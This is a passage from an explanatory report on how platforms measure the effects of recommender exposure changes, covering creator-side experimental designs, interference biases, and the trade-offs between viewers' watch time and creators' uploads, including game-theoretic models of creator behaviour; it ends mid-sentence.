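In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Recommender Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading a creator split can be on the short-video platform of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. They tested a new re-ranking algorithm that changed videos' chances of being shown. For eight days, they ran three "universes" side by side, each with about 34,000 videos and a similar number of viewers. Viewers could see only videos from their own universe.

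In the first universe, half the creators got the new algorithm and half kept the old one, as in an ordinary creator test. The second universe used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one. Treated and control creators never competed in those two universes, so comparing them gave a benchmark for the true effect. The table shows the results for three outcomes, whose meaning Weixin kept confidential.

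| Outcome | Benchmark | Simple comparison of creators | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to zero | Positive | Close to zero |
| 2 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

All the positive and negative results were statistically significant. The simple comparison was wrong for two of the three outcomes. For the second outcome it had the wrong sign, so a company that wanted to raise that outcome would have launched an algorithm that lowered it. One experiment cannot show how often this happens.

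The corrected estimate uses only data from the first universe. Zhan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the recommender. For each viewer and video, it estimates a score under the old algorithm and the amount the new one adds. The chance of showing video *k* is then

exp(score of *k*) / Σ exp(score of each candidate)

Suppose two videos have equal scores and the new algorithm multiplies exp(score) by 1.5. If only one video is treated, its chance of being shown is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 60%. If both are treated, each has a chance of 1.5/(1.5 + 1.5) = 50%, the same as before the change. A model fitted to the 60/40 split can therefore predict that a full launch would leave both chances unchanged. To estimate an outcome such as likes, Zhan and colleagues multiply each video's chance of being shown by the viewer's predicted response, then add a term that corrects for errors in the networks.

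This method takes far fewer resources than separate universes, but it works best for changes late in the pipeline, when few candidates remain. On Weixin, the network chose among only 15 videos per request, while a change to retrieval could involve far more. The method also assumes the supply of videos is fixed, so it can correct an estimate of exposure but cannot show whether creators would post more.

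### Separating both sides

The benchmark on Weixin was a co-diverted test, which splits viewers and creators together. In Google's version, as Su and colleagues describe it, each group might get 5% of viewers and 5% of videos, and viewers see only videos from their own group. All of a creator's videos go to the same group. The equal percentages matter because they let 5% of viewers give each video in their group about as much extra exposure as it would get from a full launch. The same viewers could not noticeably change the exposure of the platform's entire catalogue.

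If treated creators post more, only treated viewers see the extra videos. A co-diverted test can therefore measure how exposure affects posting and how that change in posting affects watch time. None of the less resource-intensive designs can measure both.

The main drawback is that every viewer has fewer videos to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, with a test that used the same algorithm for every group. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers. The first could see new and little-seen content from 70% of creators, and the second from only 10%. A third group contained 2% of viewers and 2% of creators. The table compares the second and third groups' engagement with this content to the first group's.

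| Measure | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Completed stories | −19.0% | −41.8% |

The feed still had enough to show, but its best matches were worse, so people opened almost as many stories and finished fewer. Engagement with established content rose slightly, and the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. Compared with creators whose new work could reach 70% of viewers, those limited to 10% submitted 2.4% less, and those limited to 2% submitted 3.6% less.

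In a real test, both groups have equally small catalogues, so most of this loss cancels out when the platform compares them, unless the change itself works differently in a small catalogue. For example, a system that matches niche videos with the right viewers may look less useful when most niche videos are missing.

Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as

1 − *p*^(1/α)

where *p* is the share of creators that viewers can still see and α is a number fitted to the data, 14.9 for view time and 9.2 for completed stories. Keeping the loss of view time below 5% would take 47% of all viewers and creators in each group, so the platform could run only one such test at a time. For completed stories, each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two groups. The formula may even be optimistic for small tests, since it predicted a 21% loss of view time in the 2% group, where the actual loss was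 30%.

Pinterest considered co-diverted tests for its exploration system and decided against them. Gudmundsson and colleagues give three reasons:

- Dividing all the content consistently would cost too much, because each of Pinterest's main surfaces draws on several collections of images, videos and products.
- A test on a small percentage of the content cannot accurately measure how users would respond with the full catalogue.
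- Smaller catalogues make the product worse for the people in the test, which limits how many tests Pinterest can run at once.

Snap's results support the second and third objections. Pinterest instead splits only users and compares how much they engage with under-explored content. Gudmundsson and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration in the treatment group can also help this content in the control group, so the test may understate the gain. They consider this leakage minimal, partly because the two groups usually see different items. Their method is much faster, but it cannot show whether a change leads creators to post more.

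### Testing a creator's whole audience

On a social network, a platform can change the feeds of one creator's audience and measure what happens to that creator. LinkedIn calls the creator an *ego*, the creator's connections *alters*, and the group an *ego cluster*. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes how the company picked about 200,000 egos and randomly assigned each one to treatment or control. If an ego was assigned to treatment, all its alters got the new feed; otherwise, they all got the old one.

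This avoids the 60/40 problem because the new rule applies to every creator in a treated feed, including the ego's competitors. The connections can also keep access to the full catalogue.

However, clusters overlap. If someone is connected to two egos in different groups, that person's feed can match only one ego's group. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) describes how LinkedIn limits the *loss rate*, the share of an ego's connections who end up outside the cluster. If 40 of a creator's 200 connections belong to other clusters, the loss rate is 20%, and the test will usually understate the effect because part of the audience didn't get the change. According to *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023), clusters were loose and overlapped too much when LinkedIn defined an audience as all of a member's connections.

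The test is also imprecise because it measures outcomes only for the egos, even though millions of people may get a changed feed. This may be why the 3.5% rise in creator retention that Tu and colleagues found at LinkedIn was not statistically significant.

Ego clusters suit feeds where a creator's audience is mostly connections or followers. They are much less useful for a short-video feed that shows creators mainly to strangers. Zhan and colleagues ruled out clusters on Weixin because its content markets were too interconnected.

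### Merging two rankings

*Counterfactual interleaving* splits creators into groups but tries to give each creator the position they would have if their assigned algorithm ranked every item. For every viewer, the platform ranks all the items twice, once with the old algorithm and once with the new one. It then merges the two rankings into one feed, placing control creators' items by the old ranking and treated creators' items by the new one. In the 60/40 example, boosting everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, so every item keeps its place and the test correctly shows no effect.

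The difficulty is that two items can be assigned the same position. Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C, D and the new one is A, C, B, D. A and B are in the control group and take their positions from the old ranking, while C and D are in the treatment group and take theirs from the new one. A is then first and D fourth, but B and C are both second. Engineers at Facebook Marketplace made such conflicts rare by including only about 1% of sellers in the test, but a test with so few sellers needs enormous traffic to detect an effect.

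Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, developed a method at LinkedIn that allows larger groups. It follows two principles:

- *Consistency*: an item's chances of ending up in each final position must depend only on where its own algorithm ranked it, not on which group it is in.
- *Monotonicity*: an item that its own algorithm ranks higher must get at least as much attention, on average, as one it ranks lower.

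Breaking ties with a fair coin violates consistency when the groups differ in size. Suppose 95% of creators are in the control group and 5% in the treatment group, and the two algorithms rank different items first. A treated item that the new algorithm ranks first ties with a control item 95% of the time, so it loses first place in 47.5% of cases. A control item that the control algorithm ranks first ties with a treated item only 5% of the time, so it loses first place in 2.5% of cases. The test would therefore make the new algorithm look worse than it is. If the treated item wins 95% of ties instead, each of these items loses first place in 4.75% of cases.

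Wang and Ba's method orders items by the positions their algorithms give them. When two items tie for a position, the one from the smaller group has a better chance of getting it. They proved that if one algorithm ranks items in the best possible order for the outcome being measured, a test that follows both principles will favour that algorithm on average. The proof assumes that an item's result equals its quality multiplied by the attention its position receives.

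Interleaving keeps the full catalogue and can include many creators. But every viewer sees a mix of recommendations from the two algorithms, so the platform needs a separate viewer test to measure the effect on watch time. Neither test can measure how much viewers benefit if treated creators post more, because all viewers can see the extra videos.

### Feedback between the groups

A careful split can still fail if the two groups influence each other through the recommender's training data. As before, suppose cooking viewers would watch C for 23 seconds, not the predicted 18. The platform shows C to some of the treated viewers, learns the true figure and retrains its model. If both groups use that model, cooking viewers in the control group will also see C. Both groups then gain 3 seconds per cooking viewer, so the test shows no benefit from the exploration that produced the gain.

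Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this *symbiosis bias*. In their simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, it made one algorithm's success rate look almost ten times too high in the worst cases. They also found signs of it in a real test that boosted recent content in some countries but not others. During the test, viewers watched recent content more in control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries. Other similarities between the countries could explain part of this correlation.

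The platform can train a separate model for each group on only that group's data. Each model then has less data to learn from, and the comparison is unfair if one algorithm needs more data than the other or one group is larger. The platform can avoid the difference in size by making the groups equal and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. In most of the simulations, co-diverted tests reduced the bias more than separate training data did, and splitting users into clusters reduced it least. Clustering did not, however, deprive either algorithm of data or items.

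Exposure controllers create another kind of feedback. Suppose a platform tests a faster schedule for giving each new video its first 200 impressions. By noon, treated videos have 100 impressions and control videos have 20. In an interleaving test, the new algorithm ranks all the videos, and it gives the control videos a larger bonus because they are further behind schedule. Treated videos therefore rank lower than they would after a full launch, when every video would have about 100 impressions by noon. Zhu, Cai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that interleaving understates a positive effect when a platform paces exposure like this (*Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, 2024).

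Zhu and colleagues also describe a misleading test of advertisements at Tencent, which owns Weixin. Tencent adjusts each ad's score during the day if earlier predictions were too high or too low, and it wanted to make these adjustments less volatile. The new method did better in simulations, but an interleaving test with 10% of ads in each group showed a 27% drop in views and a 23% drop in advertising spending. The researchers attribute this result to feedback. They did not run a separate benchmark like Weixin's, so the true effect is unknown.

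Their evidence comes from a simple check that any platform can use. They applied the new method's adjustment to ads in both groups and compared the averages. The averages were nearly identical at the start of the day, but the treated ads' average was clearly lower by the end. If the averages for treated and control items diverge under the same algorithm, the platform should not trust the test.

### How long a test must run

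Exposure changes as soon as the ranking does, so a week is usually enough to measure it. Creators respond more slowly because they have to notice that their audience has grown, then make something and post it. At Kuaishou, the increase in active creators from DualRec built up over 21 days, and in Google's first test of a reserved slot, the increase in uploads was still growing after a month. A test of creators' posting should therefore run for at least a month, and longer if the gap between the groups is still widening. Weixin's eight-day test was long enough to compare estimates of exposure but too short to show a lasting change in what creators post.

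Finding out whether new videos build a lasting audience takes longer still. Su and colleagues ran their test for three months, during which the treated group's lead in successful videos kept growing, partly because its creators were making more videos that people liked.

Platforms cannot wait three months before every decision, so they use early measures instead:

| Platform | Early measure | Main weakness |
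|---|---|---|
| Google | Videos that earn 100 or 1,000 positive interactions in the week after their extra exposure ends | Early success may not last |
| Kuaishou | New videos that reach 1,000 impressions, of which DualRec seeks only 200 | Counts impressions, not whether people liked the video |
| Pinterest | Items that earn a set number of positive engagements within a set number of days | Says little about whether the creator will stay |
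| LinkedIn | Predicted increase in a creator's chance of posting in the next week | Relies on patterns in past behaviour, which may not be causal |

A good early measure leaves out the exposure that the change itself provides. Otherwise, a platform could guarantee success by showing every new video to 1,000 people. Google's measure leaves out this exposure, and it predicted the direction of the long-term effect but not its size. The number of videos passing 100 interactions in a week rose by 119%, and the number passing 1,000 rose by 59%. Over three months, with higher thresholds, the gain was about 50%.

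### Checking a reported result

These questions help in judging a platform's claim that an exposure change helped creators or cost viewers little:

- Did the platform split viewers, creators or both? A viewer split can support a claim about watch time, but not one about how much creators post.
- If it split only creators, did the control group lose exposure during the test? In the 60/40 example, comparing the control group's 40 impressions with its earlier 50 reveals where the gain came from.
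- If it split both, what percentage of viewers and creators did each group contain? Small groups make new content less engaging, and the change may work differently with a full catalogue.
- Did the groups share training data or an exposure controller? If so, the platform should show that treated and control items stayed level when ranked by the same algorithm.
- How long did the test run, and was the difference between the groups still growing when it ended?
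- Does the measure of success include impressions that the platform gave out as part of the change?
- Are there results for both viewers and creators, with margins of error? A finding of "no significant loss" means little if the test could not have detected a loss large enough to matter.
- Which creators gained? An average increase could come entirely from creators who were already well known.

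## What wider exposure has cost in viewing time

Short-video platforms hid some of their most followed creators in one experiment and many little-known creators' videos in another. In both, average watch time was higher when popular creators filled more of the feed, but by less than 1.5%. Researchers also found that people post more when they see lesser-known creators and when more viewers see their own work.

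### Hiding some of the most followed creators

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues studied a full-screen video platform they call Platform V, which had more than 380 million daily users by 2023. From 8 to 15 January 2021, the platform hid a random 15% of its most followed creators from 10% of users, while another 10% served as a control group. The hidden creators made up less than 0.05% of all creators. The recommender did not change, so other videos moved up each user's list to fill the gaps.

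Zeng and colleagues obtained data on 100,000 of these users, who had all watched and posted videos in the previous 30 days. In the treatment group, the typical creator in the feed had 26% fewer followers than in the control group. Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

A bigger audience cannot explain the extra posting. Treated users had no more followers than the control group at the end of the experiment, and their videos received no more engagement over the next two years. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that people who watch less have more time to make videos, and that people who see creators closer to their own level may think they too could find an audience.

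The experiment could not separate these explanations, but a rough calculation shows that the time saved might be enough on its own to explain the extra posting. Suppose a user normally watches for 60 minutes a day and posts one video every five days. Watching 1.34% less saves 48 seconds a day, and posting 2.71% more means one extra video about every six months. Over six months, the user saves about 148 minutes, long enough to film a short video.

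The experiment also says little about how famous creators would react to losing exposure. Each hidden creator could still reach 90% of users.

### Removing and boosting small creators' videos

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two 2022 experiments on a large Asian short-video platform. They defined small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of creators on the platform.

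In December 2022, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the candidates available to 4.5 million viewers, and left the candidates of 9.1 million others unchanged. Over 11 days, the first group spent 0.33% more time watching than the second, though given the margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.6%. Viewing time probably rose because small creators' videos appealed less to viewers. In separate data from the platform, viewers watched at least 90% of the video in 16% of views of small creators' videos, compared with 36% for other creators.

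Heavy viewers responded differently. Hu and colleagues classified people as active if they had watched more than a certain number of videos in the week before the test. These viewers were a small minority but accounted for 42% of watch time. Removing small creators' videos raised watch time among less active viewers. Among active viewers, the published coefficients imply a fall of about 0.1%, which could be chance, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

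Hu and colleagues think active viewers care more about variety. Staff at the platform told them that small creators often try niche subjects, and active viewers did see fewer categories of video when half of this material disappeared. But the drop was only about 0.2%, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

The other experiment ran from 18 March to 1 April 2022. The platform raised the ranking scores of 480,048 small creators and compared them with a similar number whose scores it left alone. The boosted creators got 266% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos. Their videos earned likes and comments at about the same rate per view. The boosted creators also gained almost four times as many new followers and wrote 37% more replies to comments per video, perhaps partly because they had more comments to answer.

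Roughly half the extra followers went to the 1% or so of small creators who already had the largest audiences. Hu and colleagues recommend directing exposure to this group because its members each added more videos to their usual output than other small creators did. But their usual output was far higher, so it rose by only about 3%, compared with about 6% for the rest.

The group looks like an even weaker choice because it supplied less than a tenth of the extra videos but probably received most of the extra exposure. It had received 79% of small creators' views before the test, so it would have received about four fifths of the extra exposure if that followed the same pattern.

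### Seeing smaller creators and being seen

Of the two experiments that raised posting, the one on Platform V changed people's feeds but not their audiences, and the one that boosted small creators changed only those creators' audiences. A platform that gave small creators more exposure everywhere would change both feeds and audiences at once.

What a platform should do depends on why people post more. If they post more because they see fewer famous creators, who discourage them, the platform needs to change only the feeds of people who might post. If they post more because others see their work, the platform has to show their videos to more people, and some of those viewers will get videos they like less.

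Being seen may matter mainly because it brings responses. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, examined this with an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, run before April 2023. For two weeks, Twitter raised the ranking scores of posts by a random group of users, who then received more likes, reposts and replies. Mummalaneni and colleagues used only the extra engagement that this random boost produced, because better or more active writers attract more engagement anyway. This works if the boost affected people only through the responses they received.

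On average, each extra response led a person to spend about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. People also posted more and responded more to others, with a larger relative increase in posting. Most people reacted weakly, but the 1% who reacted most strongly each spent at least 2.12 more minutes per response, about 19 times the median. People who reacted strongly tended to have older accounts, have more followers and follow more accounts, but use Twitter less regularly.

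Mummalaneni and colleagues note that equal boosts cancel out, so a platform cannot predict the effect of boosting everyone by multiplying 8.4 seconds by its number of users. It gains only by moving engagement from people who respond weakly to people who respond strongly. Moving one like from a median user to someone in the top 1% would add about two minutes of use. But strong responders tend to have more followers already, so this could give more exposure to people who need it less.

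### X's change in July 2026

X has since changed its feed. On 13 July 2026, its then head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the platform would show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them back. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier said the ranking had lacked information about mutuals, which left reply sections full of strangers. The change could affect posting through both mechanisms, because users see more posts by people they know and more of those people see theirs.

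thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, reports one measurement of the effect. Followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in the writer's feed after the change, compared with 27% in April. Some people with thousands of connections said that mutuals now filled almost their entire feed, and a few of them wanted more posts from strangers. These are individual reports, and X could have made other changes between April and July. Bier's announcement gave no figures for posting or time spent on X.

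Mutual connections are also a poor guide to who lacks an audience, since the change can greatly help someone with 5,000 mutuals but does nothing for a newcomer with none. X appears to treat newcomers separately. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the code that X had published by December 2026 can test a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing it to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. That threshold is 50 times the one Hu and colleagues used, so the accounts X treats as small include many with a substantial audience.

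### Why the costs differ

The table compares the experiments with Google's co-diverted test of a reserved slot for new items.

| Change | Who lost exposure | Who gained it | Length | Viewing | Posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform V hid popular creators (2021) | Some of the most followed creators | Other creators | 8 days | −1.34% | +2.71%, by viewers with the changed feed |
| Asian platform removed videos (2022) | Small creators | Mostly larger creators | 11 days | +0.33% | Not measured |
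| Asian platform boosted creators (2022) | Other creators | 480,048 small creators | 2 weeks | Not measured | +5.87%, by boosted creators |
| Twitter boosted posts (before April 2023) | Other users | Boosted users | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | Boosted users spent more time on Twitter | Boosted users posted more |
| Google reserved a slot (2023) | Established items | New and little-seen items | A month | −0.12% | Increased |

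The first two results have opposite signs because hiding famous creators shifted exposure toward less popular creators, while hiding small creators' videos shifted it away from them. Both results suggest that giving less popular creators more exposure reduces viewing in the short run.

The 0.33% increase is still odd, because removing videos could never increase watch time if the recommender ranked them perfectly by watch time. In the four-creator feed, removing D changes nothing when the platform ranks by engagement alone, because nobody sees D. With a floor of ten impressions, removing D adds 140 seconds. The Asian platform must therefore have been showing some small creators' videos that reduced watch time. It may have done so to help those creators, because it overestimated their appeal, or because it ranked partly by other responses, such as likes.

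When a recommender underrates new videos, it can show more of them without reducing viewing time, and doing so may even help viewers, as with Google's exploration method, which targeted the recommender's least certain predictions. Choosing suitable viewers for each upload, as Kuaishou's DualRec does, may also keep any loss of viewing time small.

The size of the change also matters. Google altered one place in the feed, while Platform V removed creators from every place, so Platform V's 1.34% loss is not an estimate of the loss from a modest exposure floor.

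The length of the tests and how they handled new videos explain some of the remaining difference. Platform V's test lasted eight days, which is too short for most extra videos to improve anyone's feed. It also split only viewers into groups, not videos, so its comparison would miss any such benefit. Google's test ran for a month and kept each group's new videos separate, so its 0.12% loss already reflects at least the early benefit of extra uploads.

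### Why viewer and creator results cannot be added

The two experiments by Hu and colleagues changed exposure by different amounts, so together they don't show that the platform could get 5.87% more videos from small creators by giving up about 0.33% of watch time. The viewer test removed half of small creators' videos from the candidates, while the creator test multiplied some small creators' exposure by 3.7. Neither measured the effect on viewers of giving all small creators 3.7 times as much exposure.

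If small creators as a group receive 10% of impressions, multiplying their share by 3.7 would give them 37%, and larger creators would lose more than a quarter of all impressions on the platform. Viewers would notice this far more than a boost for a few creators. The creator test involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic, so the extra impressions could fit without changing most feeds much.

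The percentages also measure different things. A 5.87% increase in small creators' uploads does not produce 5.87% more viewing, because people have limited time and mostly watch other creators. In the four-creator feed, suppose C posts a second cooking video. If cooking viewers would watch it for 23 seconds, which is 3 seconds longer than they watch A's video, it adds 120 seconds in total. If they would watch it for 18 seconds, it adds nothing, because they would watch A's video for longer.

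For the same reason, adding the 2.71% increase in posting on Platform V to the 5.87% increase among boosted creators would be misleading. Zeng and colleagues studied people who already posted and watched, while Hu and colleagues studied small creators, most of whom uploaded nothing during the test. Some people may also respond to both changes, but their time limits how many videos they can make.

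To measure the combined effect, a platform needs a co-diverted test, and Hu and colleagues themselves recommend testing both sides together.

### Setting a limit on lost viewing

The simplest way for a platform to choose a level of exposure is to set a limit on how much watch time it will give up, test several levels, and pick the highest one that stays within the limit. In the four-creator feed, a limit of 5% allows a loss of 130 seconds. A floor of five impressions loses 110 seconds and a floor of six loses 132, so the platform would choose five.

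In a real test, the platform should apply the limit to the largest loss within the margin of error. It should also add up the losses from all its exposure programmes, because ten changes that each lose 0.1% can together lose about 1%.

This method is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for what the platform gets in return. It would give the same floor whether creators responded with a hundred extra videos or none.

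### Trading minutes for uploads

A platform can instead decide how many minutes of viewing an extra upload is worth, and choose the level of exposure that maximises

total viewing time + *w* × number of uploads

where *w* is the value of an upload in minutes. Viewing time already counts what people watch today, so *w* should cover only further benefits, such as a better choice of videos later and a creator who stays on the platform.

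The platform should judge each increase in exposure separately. Suppose a floor of five in the four-creator feed leads creators to post three extra videos, a floor of ten leads them to post four, and the platform values each extra video at 60 seconds of viewing time. The floor of five loses 110 seconds for videos worth 180, a net gain of 70. The floor of ten loses 220 seconds for videos worth 240, a net gain of 20. Raising the floor from five to ten loses another 110 seconds for one more video worth 60, so the platform should stop at five.

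The Platform V experiment shows how much can depend on *w*. In the earlier example of a user who watches for an hour a day, each extra video came with 148 fewer minutes of viewing, so hiding the popular creators would be worthwhile only if an extra video was worth more to the platform than 148 minutes of viewing.

The watch time lost per extra video could be about three times as high for the whole platform, because users like those in the sample supplied 90% of videos but only 30% of watch time. If the platform hid the same creators from everyone, and all users responded in the same proportions, it would lose about 445 minutes for each extra video.

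To look for a better level, Zeng and colleagues built a structural model, which uses observed choices to estimate what people value and then predicts how they would react to other feeds. In the model, each user divides the day's leisure between watching videos, making them and doing other things. Leaving out random variation between people and days, the user maximises

(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log *q*) × ln(1 + *x*) + *b* × (*q* / own followers) × *y* + time for other leisure

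Here *x* is time spent watching, *y* is the number of videos posted, and *q* is the follower count of the typical recommended creator. The estimates of *a*₁ are positive, so people enjoy watching more when recommended creators have more followers. The estimates of *b* are negative, so posting becomes less attractive as recommended creators become more popular relative to the user. Each additional video in a day takes longer to make than the last.

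Because the formula uses a ratio, this discouragement is strongest for people with few followers. If the typical recommended creator has 100,000 followers, the ratio is 1,000 for a user with 100 followers and 10 for a user with 10,000. Reducing the creator's followers by 26% lowers the first ratio by 260 and the second by 2.6.

The model divides users into four types. For each type, the table lists the best popularity level for the typical recommended creator. Popularity is measured as a percentile of all uploaded videos, ranked by their creators' follower counts. On Platform V at the time, the typical recommended creator was at the 99th percentile.

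| Share of users in the sample | Effect of popular creators on watching (*a*₁) | Effect on posting (*b*) | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.55 | −70.0 | 71st percentile |
| 31% | 0.64 | −3.9 | 98th percentile |
| 27% | 0.61 | −2.8 | 98th percentile |
| 8% | 3.28 | −12.5 | 99th percentile |

In the model, the best single level for everyone was the 94th percentile, where the combined value of viewing and uploads was 5% higher than at the 99th. Setting a level for each type raised the gain to 7%. Both figures depend on the value Platform V gives to an upload, which it keeps confidential. If *w* were zero, the best level would be the 99th percentile for everyone.

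There are two other reasons to treat these levels as rough guides. When Zeng and colleagues used the model to reproduce the experiment, it predicted a 1.9% fall in watch time and a 3.5% rise in uploads, both larger than the real changes. Moving the typical creator from the 99th percentile to the 71st would also probably be a much bigger change than the 26% reduction in followers tested in the experiment.

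The model also assumes that, unless someone runs out of leisure time, extra time for making videos comes from activities other than watching. It therefore attributes the extra posting to comparison with less famous creators. The experiment did not settle why people on Platform V posted more, and if they did so because they were watching less, the recommended levels could be wrong. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not model how creators' popularity would change over time.

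### Different settings for casual and heavy viewers

Hu and colleagues propose showing more small creators' videos to active viewers and fewer to less active ones, which they argue could benefit viewers, creators and the platform. Their viewer test gives some support for treating the two groups differently. However, the test only removed videos, so it did not show whether active viewers would watch longer if the platform showed them more small creators' videos than it already does.

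Small creators could lose exposure overall. Active viewers account for about half of all video views on the platform. Suppose small creators supply 10% of what both active and less active viewers watch, and the platform cuts this to 5% for less active viewers. It would then have to raise their share above 15% among active viewers for small creators to gain exposure overall. Larger creators would lose whatever small creators gained, so the policy could not benefit every creator.

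The proposal could also leave some small creators without a suitable audience. A creator whose videos appeal to people who open the app once a week would lose viewers. A safer version would vary the number of exploratory places by viewer type but still choose the videos by individual taste. The platform would also have to review how it classifies viewers, because a casual viewer who saw only famous creators would have little chance to show an interest in anyone else.

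Zeng and colleagues instead group people by how strongly popular creators affect their watching and posting. Their study included only people who both watch and post. They expect popular videos to remain the best choice for the many people who rarely post. Neither study tested its proposed settings on a live platform.

### Watch time and users' interests

All these methods count reduced watch time as a loss, but people can spend a long time on videos they do not value. thezvi objects that X's systems predict whether someone will engage with a post, not whether they will find it valuable. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, a researcher similarly contrasts what people would deliberately choose to see with "very myopic forms of engagement". On this view, someone who watches for 48 fewer seconds a day may be no worse off.

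Mummalaneni and colleagues say many platforms use engagement because they have no direct measure of how much users benefit. Watch time partly reflects what people like, since viewers can swipe away from a dull video. When the Asian platform removed half of small creators' videos, the share of views in which people watched nearly the whole video rose slightly, from 40.16% to 40.27%. Viewing also brings in advertising revenue, part of which that platform shares with creators.

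This reply justifies counting lost watch time as a cost to the platform, but it does not show that users are worse off by the same amount. A platform should also ask users how satisfied they are and check whether they return. If watch time falls by 1% while satisfaction stays the same, the platform has lost revenue, but its users may have lost very little.

Uploads are an equally imperfect measure of what creators gain. Platform V does not pay for videos, so an extra upload is more unpaid work for its creator. In the boosting experiment, small creators benefited mainly from larger audiences, while the platform gained the 5.87% increase in uploads. A platform that chose whom to promote by extra uploads alone would not promote a good creator who would have posted just as often without help.

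## How creators respond to exposure rules

Creators decide what to make and how much, so a platform that changes how it awards exposure also changes which videos are worth making. Most of the worked examples so far have left this out by treating creators' videos as fixed. Some of creators' responses help the platform, as when small creators post more because their audiences have grown. Others defeat the purpose of the rule, as when someone opens a second account to get a second exposure guarantee.

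### Exposure as a game

Economists analyse such choices as a game. An *exposure game* consists of a set of creators, the options open to each of them (such as topics, quality or number of videos), and a rule that turns everyone's choices into exposure. Each creator's payoff is

value of the exposure received − cost of production

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per creator, where no creator can gain by changing only their own choice. It predicts where creators will settle if the exposure rule stays the same.

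Suppose C can re-edit the cooking video in the four-creator feed so that cooking viewers watch it for 21 seconds instead of 18. A can also re-edit, raising cooking viewers' watch time from 20 seconds to 22. The table shows A's and C's payoffs in impressions, after subtracting 30 for the expense of any re-edit.

| Who improves | Engagement ranking: A | Engagement ranking: C | Floor of ten: A | Floor of ten: C |
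|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Only C | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A | 70 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 70 | −30 | 40 | −20 |

Under engagement ranking, this game has no pure equilibrium. C improves to win the forty cooking viewers, and A improves to win them back. C then drops its improvement because it brings no viewers, so A drops its own too, and the cycle starts again.

With the floor, the only pure equilibrium is for neither creator to improve. C already has ten impressions and could reach only 30 by overtaking A, because D's guarantee takes ten of the cooking viewers. The floor therefore cuts C's gain from making the better cooking video from 40 impressions to 20, which no longer covers the cost.

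### How much to make

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, studied a game in which creators keep to their own subjects and choose only how often to post. Each user has a fixed amount of attention. If creator *i* posts *x*ᵢ videos, that creator's share of a user's attention is

*x*ᵢ exp(β*w*ᵢ) / Σ *x*ₖ exp(β*w*ₖ)

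where *w*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much the user likes creator *i*'s work, and the sum covers all creators. The platform chooses β, which sets how closely the feed follows users' tastes. A low β means more exploration, and at β = 0 only the number of videos counts.

Yao and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one pure equilibrium if each extra video costs a creator at least as much as the one before. They also proved that when all users have the same tastes and like some creators more than others, raising β always makes users more satisfied with what they see. Beyond some point, raising β also reduces the total number of videos.

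Suppose two creators compete for 100 impressions, users' liking is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and each video takes effort worth five impressions to make. The equilibrium depends on β as follows, where fractions of a video are averages over time.

| β | Videos from each creator | First creator's share of impressions | Average liking for what users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 0.65 |
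| 4 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 99% | 0.90 |

When β is 10, the first creator gets nearly every impression regardless of output, so neither creator gains much from posting another video. When β is 0, each can take impressions from the other just by posting more, a situation that Yao and colleagues call a "productivity arms race".

The same trade-off appeared in simulations with 1,000 users of varied tastes and 200 creators, using both artificial data and film ratings. Tuning the values of β to maximise user satisfaction plus half the number of videos raised this combined score by more than 20% compared with matching users almost exactly to their tastes. The best values meant more exploration for users who liked many creators and less for selective users.

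However, that score counts every additional video as an equal gain, whether or not anyone wants it. The model also holds quality fixed, so it cannot distinguish a better catalogue from one that has only gained filler. A platform using the model to choose β would need to count only videos that some group of viewers values.

### What to make

Creators also choose their subjects, usually without knowing what all the platform's users want. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with five creators and five users. One user has central tastes, and the other four have tastes that lie in different directions around the centre. Users would be best served if each creator made videos for a different user. That arrangement is also a pure equilibrium, but creators who change their work in small steps do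 not reach it. In the simulation, two creators stayed with the central user and two others served one outer user each. The fifth settled between the remaining two users and satisfied neither.

When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, creators moved towards the neglected users. Yao and colleagues turned this into a general rule that gives each group of users a weight and regularly updates it:

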